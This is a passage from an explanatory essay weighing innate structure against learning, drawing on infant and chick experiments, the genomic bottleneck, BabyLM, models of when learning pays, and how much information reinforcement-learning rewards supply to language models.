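These agents also started with far more mechanism than the notebook Turing described. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on measures of play as Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. Much of the playful behaviour therefore depends on what the model can already do at release. The results support adding a period of exploration to a pretrained model more than starting with a nearly empty one.

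### The case for enactive AI

Some researchers think that training on human records leaves out something that no later period of exploration can easily add. Enactive theories hold that perceiving is a skill an agent exercises by acting, and not a process of receiving data and building an internal picture. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, recommend four enactive ideas to AI researchers:

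- **Experience.** An agent has to keep interacting with the world, for much the same reason as in the big world hypothesis.
- **Inseparable action and perception.** To see, an agent must know how its movements change what it senses, for example that the scene shifts right when its eyes move left.
- **Autonomy.** What counts as success should come from the agent's own needs.
- **Embodiment.** The body determines what an agent can perceive. A ledge looks climbable only to something that can climb.

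Rafiee and Sutton borrow an example about traffic lights. A system that has only watched videos may predict green, yellow and red perfectly, but have no other knowledge to rely on when the light breaks. An enactive system could intervene and find out what is wrong.

They think reinforcement learning comes closest to the enactive ideal, because its agents gather their own data and judge actions by their consequences. But people still define the reward. A reward for progress depends less on outside standards, but an engineer has to choose that reward too.

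Rafiee and Sutton also argue that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. One of the island agents is a possible counterexample. It had recorded 50 cycles of juggling two blocks, then noticed that all 50 had taken only 2.4 seconds, although a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody had told it to check, but it needed timings from the simulated world to do so, as an enactivist would expect.

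The proposal is currently hard to test. Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that they haven't made their four ideas measurable, and they ask whether a software agent with tools would count as having a body.

### Whether staged learning can scale

The main objection to the developmental view is that staged approaches have so far scaled much worse than pretraining. The AIBO robot took about one action a second, and Oudeyer and colleagues calculated that it would need about 34 days to collect three million examples. At that rate, a trillion examples would take more than 30,000 years, and language models train on trillions of tokens. A robot's observation can contain more information than a token, and many robots or simulators can run at once, but these advantages would have to make up a very large difference.

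Supporters can reply that nobody has spent as much on developmental systems as on language models. They can also point out that children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, although what children are born with may account for some of that efficiency. These are reasons to keep trying, but no system that started with modest built-in abilities and developed in stages has yet approached the general abilities of a language model. Many robot developers now start from pretrained models too.

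The parts of the developmental view may be more useful separately than together. Cloos and colleagues propose a playful "childhood" for agents that already have a pretrained model, before people give them work. They warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions, so they would confine play to closed, fully recorded simulations. All the runs in their study cost about $8,000, so it is cheap to test whether free play is better than assigned practice.

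## What animals and infants start with

People on every side of the dispute appeal to biology. Marcus took some of his proposed primitives from research on infants, Sutton cites squirrels, and Karpathy cites the newborn zebra. Psychologists and biologists have studied what animals can do at birth, usually by testing them very young or controlling everything they see.

### The drawbridge experiment

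According to Spelke's theory of core knowledge, infants start with a few specialised systems for thinking about objects, other agents, number and places. The best-known evidence for this concerns object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Jean Piaget had concluded that infants lack this understanding until about nine months, because younger ones won't lift a cloth to get a toy hidden under it. But young infants may fail this test because they find it too hard to coordinate lifting the cloth and grasping the toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore measured how long infants looked at things.

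The experimenters tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and 12 days. The infants first watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their interest dropped (habituation). The experimenters then put a yellow box in the screen's path. In the "possible" event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and swung back. In the "impossible" event, the screen seemed to pass through the box and complete the full 180 degrees. The experimenters produced this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, empty stage.

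The infants looked longer at the full swing, which the box should have made impossible. They had just grown tired of that movement, so an infant who had forgotten the box should have preferred the shorter, newer one. The preference for the full swing disappeared in a control experiment where the box stood to one side and blocked neither swing. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, got the same result at four and a half months, but at three and a half months only the infants who habituated quickly showed it.

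Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, proposed a simpler explanation. Infants sometimes prefer a familiar sight until they have finished taking it in, so they may have looked longer at the full swing because they already knew it. Bogartz and colleagues wrote looking time as a sum:

looking time = L ± S ± B ± P

L is the infant's general level of looking. S is the effect of a change in the swing since habituation, added if the swing has changed and subtracted if it hasn't. B does the same for the presence of the box. P is surprise, added for an impossible event and subtracted for a possible one. For infants who got used to the full swing with no box, the model gives

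- impossible event: L − S + B + P
- possible event: L + S + B − P
- difference: 2P − 2S

The 1985 experiment can't separate surprise from a preference for the familiar swing, because either one (P above zero or S below zero) can make the difference positive. For infants who got used to the short swing with the box present, the difference becomes 2P + 2S, so comparing the groups isolates surprise.

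Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events, then tested every infant on four. The familiarity or novelty of an event, rather than its impossibility, explained how long the infants looked. In another experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the swing fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar one, as this explanation predicts.

Their explanation does not easily account for the 1985 control, in which infants should also have preferred the familiar swing. The dispute shows how much interpretation looking times need, since they show that an infant noticed a difference but not why it held the infant's attention. Even if Baillargeon and colleagues are right, five-month-olds have had five months to learn, so the drawbridge experiment is better evidence for an early ability than for an innate one.

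### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

Justin Wood's group raises chicks in rooms without objects, which would be unethical to do with babies. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. They also imprint on the first conspicuous object they see, treating it as a mother and staying close to it, so where a chick goes shows the researchers where it expects the object to be.

*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes strict controls on what the chicks saw. The eggs hatched in darkness, and the researchers wore night-vision goggles to carry the chicks to their chambers. The chambers contained no solid objects. The food was grain, because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape. Two screens showed virtual objects, and ceiling cameras tracked each chick.

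Eight chicks grew up in a world where objects never moved behind one another, and still passed tests of object permanence. Another eight saw objects disappear from view and reappear somewhere else, as if they had teleported. After thousands of these events and no normal ones, these chicks still behaved as if hidden objects stay on their path. Sixteen chicks is a small sample, although the cameras collected a lot of data on each one. The results are much stronger evidence for core knowledge than the drawbridge experiment, because none of the chicks had a chance to learn object permanence by sight, and the second group kept it even when their experience contradicted it. They don't settle the question for human infants, who are far less developed at birth.

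Chicks can also recognise an object from new angles after seeing only that object, from a limited range of views. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this with machine learning systems, which typically need thousands to millions of labelled images. Because the chicks and the machines received very different data, the contrast may support nativism less than it seems to.

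*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) made the comparison fairer. The researchers built a copy of the chicks' chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual animal around it, and trained convolutional networks on what the animal would have seen. The networks then solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood reported the same result for vision transformers, which lack most of convolution's built-in structure. They did help the transformers in one way, by using labelled images to train the final step that turned the network's internal signals into an answer.

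A fairly general learner can acquire object recognition from a chick's visual experience. Much of the apparent gap between chicks and neural networks came from comparing a moving view of one object with collections of unrelated photographs. The network results remove one reason for thinking that the skill must be innate, though they don't show that chicks learn it in the same way.

### What fits in a genome

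The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he points out that spiders are born ready to hunt, before they have had time to learn how. Related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. He then asks how a genome could hold such abilities.

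A human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A list of every connection would therefore need

10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list of connections is about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome did nothing else. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his own figures give. Recording the strength of each connection would make the list longer still. The genome of the tiny worm *C. elegans* is large enough to hold such a list. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection needs 302², or about 91,000, bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

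Zador concludes that a mammal's genome can hold only rules for wiring a brain, a point Patel later made to Karpathy. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Zador calls the limit on what can pass from parent to offspring the genomic bottleneck, and suggests it may be useful because it pushes evolution towards rules that work in many situations. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so a larger human genome was presumably possible.

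Zador uses this arithmetic to argue for innate mechanisms, but it supports empiricism at least as much, because it limits how much specific knowledge a newborn mammal can have and leaves development and experience to settle most of the details. Zador himself says that innate mechanisms and learning work together. Rat pups, for example, form a map of space in the brain the first time they explore outside the nest, so the capacity to make maps is innate, but each map has to be learned.

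### Squeezing a network through a small genome

The argument leaves open whether a few simple rules could specify a skill as particular as building a web. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with two neural networks. One does the task and stands for the brain. The other is much smaller and stands for the genome. The method repeats four steps:

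1. The "brain" network trains briefly on its task.
2. Every neuron in it has a binary label. The "genome" network receives the labels of two neurons and learns to predict the strength of the connection between them.
3. The "genome" network generates a complete new set of connections, which only approximates the old one.
4. The "brain" network starts again from those connections.

After many rounds, the researchers tested a newly generated "brain" that had done no training of its own. Guessing would score 10% on each task in the table.

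| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the digit task, the team generated a network with 636,010 parameters from 1,973 numbers. When they shuffled the generated connections, the score fell to chance, so the skill depended on the pattern of connections and not just their typical sizes. In the shooting video game BeamRider, a network kept nearly all its skill when compressed 3,570-fold.

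Zador, a co-author, had hoped that such a start would also speed up learning, but it didn't in the photograph task. The compressed networks started with a higher score, then improved just as a network that started from random connections did after reaching that score. A start compressed from the digit task didn't help with pictures of clothing either, and learning was slightly slower than from scratch.

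Other tests went better. Shuvaev and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated cheetah run. Networks that started from random connections often learned to make it slide on its back or tumble, while those that inherited their connections in compressed form made it run normally. When the team raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks also adapted faster than networks that had inherited every connection uncompressed. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to networks with memory and reports that the compressed ones do as well as others and handle harder tasks better.

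These experiments make Zador's account more plausible by showing that a small set of rules can encode a specific skill. But 3,570-fold compression is still far less than the 600,000-fold a human brain would require. The method also doesn't show how to obtain built-in capability without learning, because the "genome" copied what trained networks had learned, whereas an animal's genes don't record what the animal learns.

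### Whether imitation is a basic way of learning

Sutton told Patel that psychologists recognise basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. Research on newborns once seemed to contradict his claim about imitation.

Facial gestures are the hardest for a baby to copy, because it can see someone else's tongue but not its own. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that babies two to three weeks old can copy them. In one experiment, 12 infants sucked a pacifier while an adult opened his mouth or stuck out his tongue. The pacifier kept the infants from responding too early, so the adult couldn't adjust his timing to theirs. He then made a blank face and removed the pacifier, and a camera recorded the infant for 150 seconds. An assistant who didn't know what each infant had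 seen counted the gestures. The infants stuck out their tongues more after seeing a tongue, and opened their mouths more after seeing an open mouth. Meltzoff and Moore suggested that people are born able to match the movements they see to the movements they feel themselves make.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*. They showed 106 infants 11 demonstrations, including faces, hand movements, sounds, and a spoon that poked out of a tube, at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Each gesture therefore had ten controls. The main analysis used the 64 infants with enough data. These infants stuck out their tongues more when shown a tongue than when shown a grasping hand, but no more than when shown a happy face, a sad face or an open mouth.

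The team could also reproduce the older finding. When an open mouth was the only control, infants seemed to imitate tongue protrusion at one week and at nine weeks. But at no age did infants make any gesture more often when shown it than when shown each of the ten controls, which suggests that earlier studies used too few controls.

Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws in the study. For example, it showed each gesture for at most 30 seconds, and it tested an "ee" sound that newborns can't physically produce. They reanalysed the same data and found that infants imitated sticking out the tongue at all four ages. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* adds that most failures came from infants more than a week old, and reports success with 42 newborns aged three days or less.

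In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations, but results varied widely. None of the 13 differences in method they tested explained the variation, but the researchers' institution was associated with it. Either some laboratories use an effective technique that nobody has identified, or newborns don't imitate and flexible analysis has produced the positive results. Neither side is neutral, since Davis and several co-authors worked on the 2016 study and Meltzoff is defending his own discovery. Even if newborns do imitate, the solid evidence covers little more than sticking out the tongue.

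Heyes (2016) concludes in *Imitation* that people learn to imitate. In her theory, a baby learns to link the sight of a movement with the feel of making it because the two often occur together, for instance when a parent copies the baby. Some training experiments with adults support this. Normally, watching someone move their index finger activates the muscles of the viewer's own index finger. After people practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, that sight activated the muscles of their little finger more.

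Whatever its origin, imitation becomes very strong in children. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward from a box, including some pointless steps in the demonstration. When the box was transparent and the steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children kept copying them. Great apes usually reproduce a result in their own way, and the apes that imitate best are those raised by people.

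Songbirds complicate Sutton's claim. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song matches. The adult provides a target, but the bird has to find the right muscle movements by trial and error, as Sutton said infants do.

His claim is therefore reasonable as a statement about what most mammals share, but it is a weak argument against training machines by imitation. Imitation is hard for a baby because it must translate a face it sees into movements it feels. A language model doesn't need to do this because it reads and produces the same kind of thing, words. Imitation can therefore be an easy way for a machine to start, even if its difficulty makes it rare in animals.

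### How much language a child needs

Children in the United States typically hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, so by age 13 many have heard fewer than 100 million. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed roughly 100,000 times as much.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, with limits of 100 million and 10 million words, and a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) explains that the contest aims to find more efficient training methods and to make experiments on models more relevant to people.

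According to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025), a model called GPT-BERT won both standard tracks of the 2024 BabyLM challenge against a field of 50 entries. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Its developers, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, tested it on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. It preferred the grammatical sentence about 86% of the time after training on 100 million words and about 81% after 10 million, compared with 50% for guessing. On a similar paired test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored only about 58% and 55%. Apparently, a model without innate grammatical rules can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but that is not enough text to learn how the world works.

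*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 contest ranked models separately on language skill and on likeness to people. The winner for language skill on 10 million words also learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which include tests of whether a model has difficulty with the same words as human readers and whether it learns words in the same order as children. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that 18 teams entered that contest, and that one of the leading entries adapted its training to the Chinese writing system.

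The budget is more generous than it sounds, because a model may go through the text ten times, processing up to a billion words, and the rules don't limit computing power. But a child also sees what people are talking about, and can point, ask questions and get answers.

Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake added sight in "Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child" (2024). One child wore a camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which recorded 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking life in that period. Their network received still frames from the video and transcripts of what adults said. It learned to give matching internal codes to frames and sentences that occurred together, and different codes to those that didn't.

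The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four frames from the child's video. Across 22 words, it picked the right frame 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7% on the same test. When the researchers shuffled the speech so that it no longer matched the pictures, the network's score fell almost to chance. The network scored 34.7% on clean photographs of objects it had not seen.

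A general learner can therefore pick up some word meanings without built-in assumptions about objects or how words work. But the result covers only a small part of what a two-year-old knows, mostly the names of visible things, and the network got its words already separated and spelled out. The network also learned from a recording of the child's experience, without acting itself. The child chose where to look, and adults probably often talked about what had caught his attention.

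### Limits that machines don't share

A genome's small capacity forces each mammal to learn much for itself, but an AI system doesn't have this limit at release because a company can copy a trained network exactly. Composer 2's 1.04 trillion weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 1.7 × 10¹³ bits, or 2,800 times the capacity of a human genome. An AI system also doesn't have to survive its first week or learn a language from what people happen to say near it. Animals show that a rich starting point and fast learning can work well together, but not that engineers have to design the starting point by hand.

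Zador anticipated this objection. He accepts that planes fly without resembling birds, but argues that people want AI to match human abilities so closely that it would have to be built like a brain. That now looks wrong for much intellectual work, since language models write software and prove theorems with an architecture that isn't modelled on the cortex. His argument remains more plausible for physical skills, where machines can't draw on a record of human practice comparable to the trillions of words that language models learn from.

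Children's efficiency with language shows that a learning system can manage with far less data than AI companies use. This efficiency matters a great deal for a robot that has to collect its own data, but a company that already has the text can do without it.

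## When learning pays and when a built-in response does better

Zador's calculation shows how little information a genome can hold, but not which abilities are worth building in and which an animal should learn. Theorists have studied this question with mathematical models that quantify the drawbacks of learning. The same models apply to machines, but the conclusions can differ because machines can share what they learn.

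### The no-free-lunch theorem

Marcus relied on David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem when he argued that every learner needs priors. In the version for yes-or-no questions, a learner sees the right answers for some cases and has to predict the others. Every learner's accuracy on the unseen cases, averaged over all possible sets of answers, is exactly 50%.

Suppose a learner knows that one mushroom is poisonous and another is safe, and has to judge a third. The third could be either, since both possibilities fit what the learner has seen. If both are equally likely, any prediction has an even chance of being right. Seeing more of the other mushrooms doesn't help, because each example only shows whether that particular mushroom is poisonous.

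The no-free-lunch theorem gives every possible set of answers equal weight, and almost all of those sets have no pattern. If each of a hundred mushrooms is either poisonous or edible, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. Fewer than 2⁸⁰ computer programs are shorter than 80 bits, so fewer than one set in a million has a description that short. A world where all the red mushrooms are poisonous belongs to this minority, but the theorem's average mostly covers worlds where poisonous mushrooms are distributed at random. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about learning in worlds with patterns, though *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use it to argue that no general-purpose learning method exists and that researchers should concentrate on particular domains.

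*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning wherever the true answers are simple, so one general prior can serve many domains. The theorem therefore gives no particular support to Marcus's list of innate concepts. It also doesn't address how long learning takes or how much harm mistakes do along the way, which often matter more in practice.

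### When trying costs more than it is worth

Even a learner with a good prior may do better not to learn. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) show this in *Learning Not to Learn* with an agent that chooses between two options T times in its life. Option A always gives a reward of 0. Option B's average reward is drawn anew for each life from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation sₚ, and individual rewards vary around that average with standard deviation sₗ. An animal might face such a choice between a familiar leaf and an unknown berry.

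B is usually worse than A, but with sₚ = 1 it is better in about 16% of lives. The agent tries B n times, estimates B's average payoff, and then commits to whichever option looks better. If n is zero, it takes A every time, which amounts to a built-in response.

Lange and Sprekeler found the best n numerically, but the expected gain also has an exact formula:

1. After n tries, the agent's best estimate of B's average lies between its prior guess of −1 and the average payoff it saw. The weight on what it saw is w = sₚ²/(sₚ² + sₗ²/n), which rises towards 1 with more tries.
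2. Before the agent starts, the average it is going to see has a variance of sₚ² + sₗ²/n. The estimate therefore has a mean of −1 and a variance of w² times that amount, which simplifies to s² = sₚ⁴/(sₚ² + sₗ²/n).
3. The agent commits to B only if the estimate is above zero. Each remaining choice is then worth the estimate if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On average this comes to sφ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative distribution.
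4. The n tries cost 1 each on average, and T − n choices remain.

The expected gain over always taking A is

−n + (T − n)[sφ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s)]

With sₚ = sₗ = 1, it works out as follows:

| Tries of B | Gain in a life of 20 choices | Life of 41 | Life of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.52 | 0.005 | 1.49 |
| 2 | −1.22 | −0.30 | 2.27 |
| 3 | −2.09 | −0.98 | 2.17 |
| 4 | −3.05 | −1.81 | 1.68 |

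An agent with 100 choices to make should try B twice. With only 20 choices, it should never try B, even though B would be better in one life out of six, because it would have too little time left to use what it learned. Learning becomes worthwhile at 41 choices. This threshold would be lower if the agent could keep reconsidering instead of committing after a fixed number of tries.

Changing the other two numbers shows two different reasons not to learn. If sₚ falls to 0.5, lives are so alike that even perfect knowledge of B is worth only about 0.4 over 100 choices, less than the agent loses on a single try. If sₗ rises to 3 and sₚ stays at 1, B is worth as much as before, but the agent needs nine tries to learn what it previously learned from one, and learning is worthwhile only in lives of about 370 choices or more. Biologists would readily expect evolution to build in a response to something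 that never varies. Less obviously, evolution can also build in a response that is often wrong, because an individual would take too long to find out whether it is wrong.

Lange and Sprekeler then tested whether neural networks would find these strategies on their own. They trained 400 small networks with memory on different combinations of sₚ and sₗ. Training changed the weights over 30,000 lives, much as evolution shapes a species. Within each life the weights stayed fixed, so a network could adapt only through its memory, as a language model does when it learns in context. The networks largely matched the theory. Some explored and then chose, others always took A, and the boundary between the two groups moved in the predicted direction when lives were longer.

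Near the boundary, the outcome also depended on the networks' random starting points. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting points, under conditions chosen so that learning was slightly better. Some never tried B, while the rest explored it to varying degrees. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies. So a designer who trains one system and sees it ignore new evidence can't conclude that ignoring it was the best policy for those conditions.

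The pattern also held in a more complicated task, where agents moved around a small grid looking for rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest in any of 11. Agents trained for short lives walked straight to the small reward, while those trained for longer ones searched for the medium reward and eventually the large one. Agents did worse when their lives in testing were much shorter or longer than in training. Lange and Sprekeler warn that this could be a problem in robotics. Someone who wants a robot to adapt quickly, before it damages itself, would train it for short trials, which might teach it not to explore at all.

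### How learning can speed up the evolution of instincts

Learning can also help evolution produce built-in responses. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed in a simulation how it could work.

Each simulated organism had 20 connections that could be on or off, and only one of the million or so combinations was useful. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so evolution could not build on partial success. With 1,000 organisms per generation, it would take about 1,000 generations to find the right combination by chance, and mating would probably break it up immediately.

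Hinton and Nowlan therefore let genes leave connections undecided. On average, a quarter of an organism's genes fixed a connection on, a quarter fixed it off, and half left it undecided. The organism then set its undecided connections at random, with 1,000 tries in its life to find the right combination. The sooner it succeeded, the more offspring it had, up to 20 times as many as an organism that never did.

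An organism with ten correct genes and ten undecided ones needs about 1,024 (2¹⁰) tries on average and has a 62% chance of succeeding within its life. An organism with eleven correct genes needs half as many tries. Because of learning, each additional correct gene brings an advantage, so evolution can improve the organisms step by step. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. In the simulation, wrong genes soon became rare and correct ones spread, although no organism could pass on what it had learned.

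This process, the Baldwin effect, slows down before everything is built in. With five undecided genes, an organism needs about 32 of its 1,000 tries and has about 97% of the maximum number of offspring. Selection to fix the remaining genes is therefore weak.

*Learning Not to Learn* helps explain when a trait should become built in. Something that stays the same for many generations is worth building in, because otherwise each individual has to discover it again. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation is highly artificial. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that the simulated organisms search at random, which is hardly learning in the usual sense. The result also needs a stable target, since a built-in answer becomes a handicap when the right combination changes.

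### How much one attempt can teach

In Lange and Sprekeler's model, a try gives the agent a noisy measurement of what it wants to know. A language model often gets less from a pass-or-fail reward. If it passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits

This peaks at one bit when p is one half. It shrinks as success becomes rare, because nearly every result is an expected failure, and it reaches zero at p = 0, which is the cold-start problem. If the learner sees the correct answer instead, it gains log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it had given to that answer.

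| Chance of being right | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Patel, who made this comparison in 2025, argued that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computation, so a model that learned only by trial and error would spend most of its training in the upper rows. Some readers doubted that the amounts would be similar, because the known scaling laws describe a model's prediction error, not its pass rate. Others corrected the mathematics. On average, pass-or-fail feedback can't be more informative than seeing the right answer, because a learner that sees the answer can work out whether its own guess was correct. The table would seem to show otherwise if it continued past a pass rate of one half. If four answers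 are equally likely, for example, seeing the right one gives 2 bits, while testing one guess gives about 0.81. These corrections don't change the main point for hard tasks.

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the start-up Thinking Machines in September 2025, counts the bits in real training runs. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the model could take in at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, made 5.3 million attempts. Text carries roughly one bit per token for a trained language model, so by this count R1-Zero received no more information than about 5.3 million tokens of text would hold, which is about as many words as an American child hears in a year.

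Schulman used the count to predict that a model shouldn't need to change all its weights to absorb the little information that reinforcement learning supplies. His team froze an 8-billion-weight model and trained only a small add-on with about 3 million adjustable numbers. The model with the add-on learned mathematics as well as one whose weights could all change. He limited the claim to methods that use one reward at the end of an attempt. An agent that learns to predict its observations could get far more information from each attempt, as Sutton argues.

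The philosopher Toby Ord drew a more pessimistic conclusion in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Ord estimated that a pretraining token supplies up to 16 bits of information at first and about 3 bits for most of training. A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before receiving one bit, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the areas that companies choose and to do little elsewhere, whereas pretraining had improved thousands of skills nobody had targeted. But he added that the figures are upper limits, that partial credit could raise them, and that much of the information in internet text has little use.

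His last caveat became the main reply. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning often improves a language model within ten steps, which pretraining almost never does. Its explanation is that a reward concerns exactly what the developer wants, while most of what a model learns from predicting text has no bearing on whether it completes a task. It also acknowledges that a few bits of relevant information help only a model that is already close to succeeding, and are too few to learn a language from.

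*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the necessary change can be tiny. Training could adjust only 13 numbers (26 bytes in total), each of which shifts many of a model's weights together in a fixed pattern. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while training the same numbers on worked solutions raised it to 83%. Part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, since the paper also cites another team's score of 88% for the untrained model. The result on harder tests is more convincing. With 196 adjustable numbers, the average over six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40% to 53%, close to the 55% reached by training all 7.6 billion weights.

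When a model starts further from success, examples can work much better than reinforcement learning. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 puzzles about why an AI training run had failed. On the hard ones, a model initially scored 0.311. Training on 1,200 worked examples raised its score to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning without the examples raised it only to 0.314. Fifteen steps is a short run, but even 60 steps after the examples didn't measurably improve the score on similar puzzles, and raised it by only a third of a point on unfamiliar ones. Most remaining mistakes were the same in every attempt, so the model could learn little from comparing attempts.

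Nobody has a general rule for choosing between learning and a built-in response. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the mathematics, says it is an open problem when a learner needs richer feedback than pass-or-fail rewards.

### Experience that copies can share

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but a company can run many copies of an AI system at once and give all of them what each one learns.

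Sharing results among copies of an agent can make learning well worthwhile, even when no copy lives longer or learns faster. Lange and Sprekeler's agent with a life of 20 choices does best never to try option B. But if 1,000 copies face the same B, 50 of them try it once while the others take A, and all of them then act on the combined result, the average gain is about 1.5 per copy. Perfect knowledge from the start would bring only about 1.7.

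Sharing what they learn also helps copies of an agent when conditions change. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing world, the time before conditions change matters in the way an agent's lifetime does in a stable one. If the best choice changes every 20 steps, a single agent can't keep up, but 1,000 copies can find it in one step and use it for the other 19.

Pooling works only for facts the copies have in common. If B's payoff varies by copy, as preferences vary by client, the other 999 can supply a better prior, but each copy still has to learn its own payoff. The big world hypothesis suggests that many facts are local in this way. Pooling also spreads errors, because copies that act on the same mistaken result will all make the wrong choice.

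Passing a skill from one language model to another takes much less computing than finding it in the first place. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes an experiment from October 2025 that measured the difference. The team trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 70 steps. They then returned to the original model and had it write its own solutions while the trained model graded every token. The original model matched the trained model in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less computing. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning had gone into finding a good strategy, and the original model didn't have to repeat that search.

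*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026), a study of where to use scarce test problems, found a similar division of labour. Pass-or-fail rewards were most useful for models able to discover better behaviour, while token-by-token teaching was better for passing that behaviour on.

Developers now combine different kinds of experience by training separate specialist models and then training one model to learn from all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists, including ones for web search, safety and knowing when not to answer. The combined model attempts a task, and the specialist for that subject corrects it token by token.

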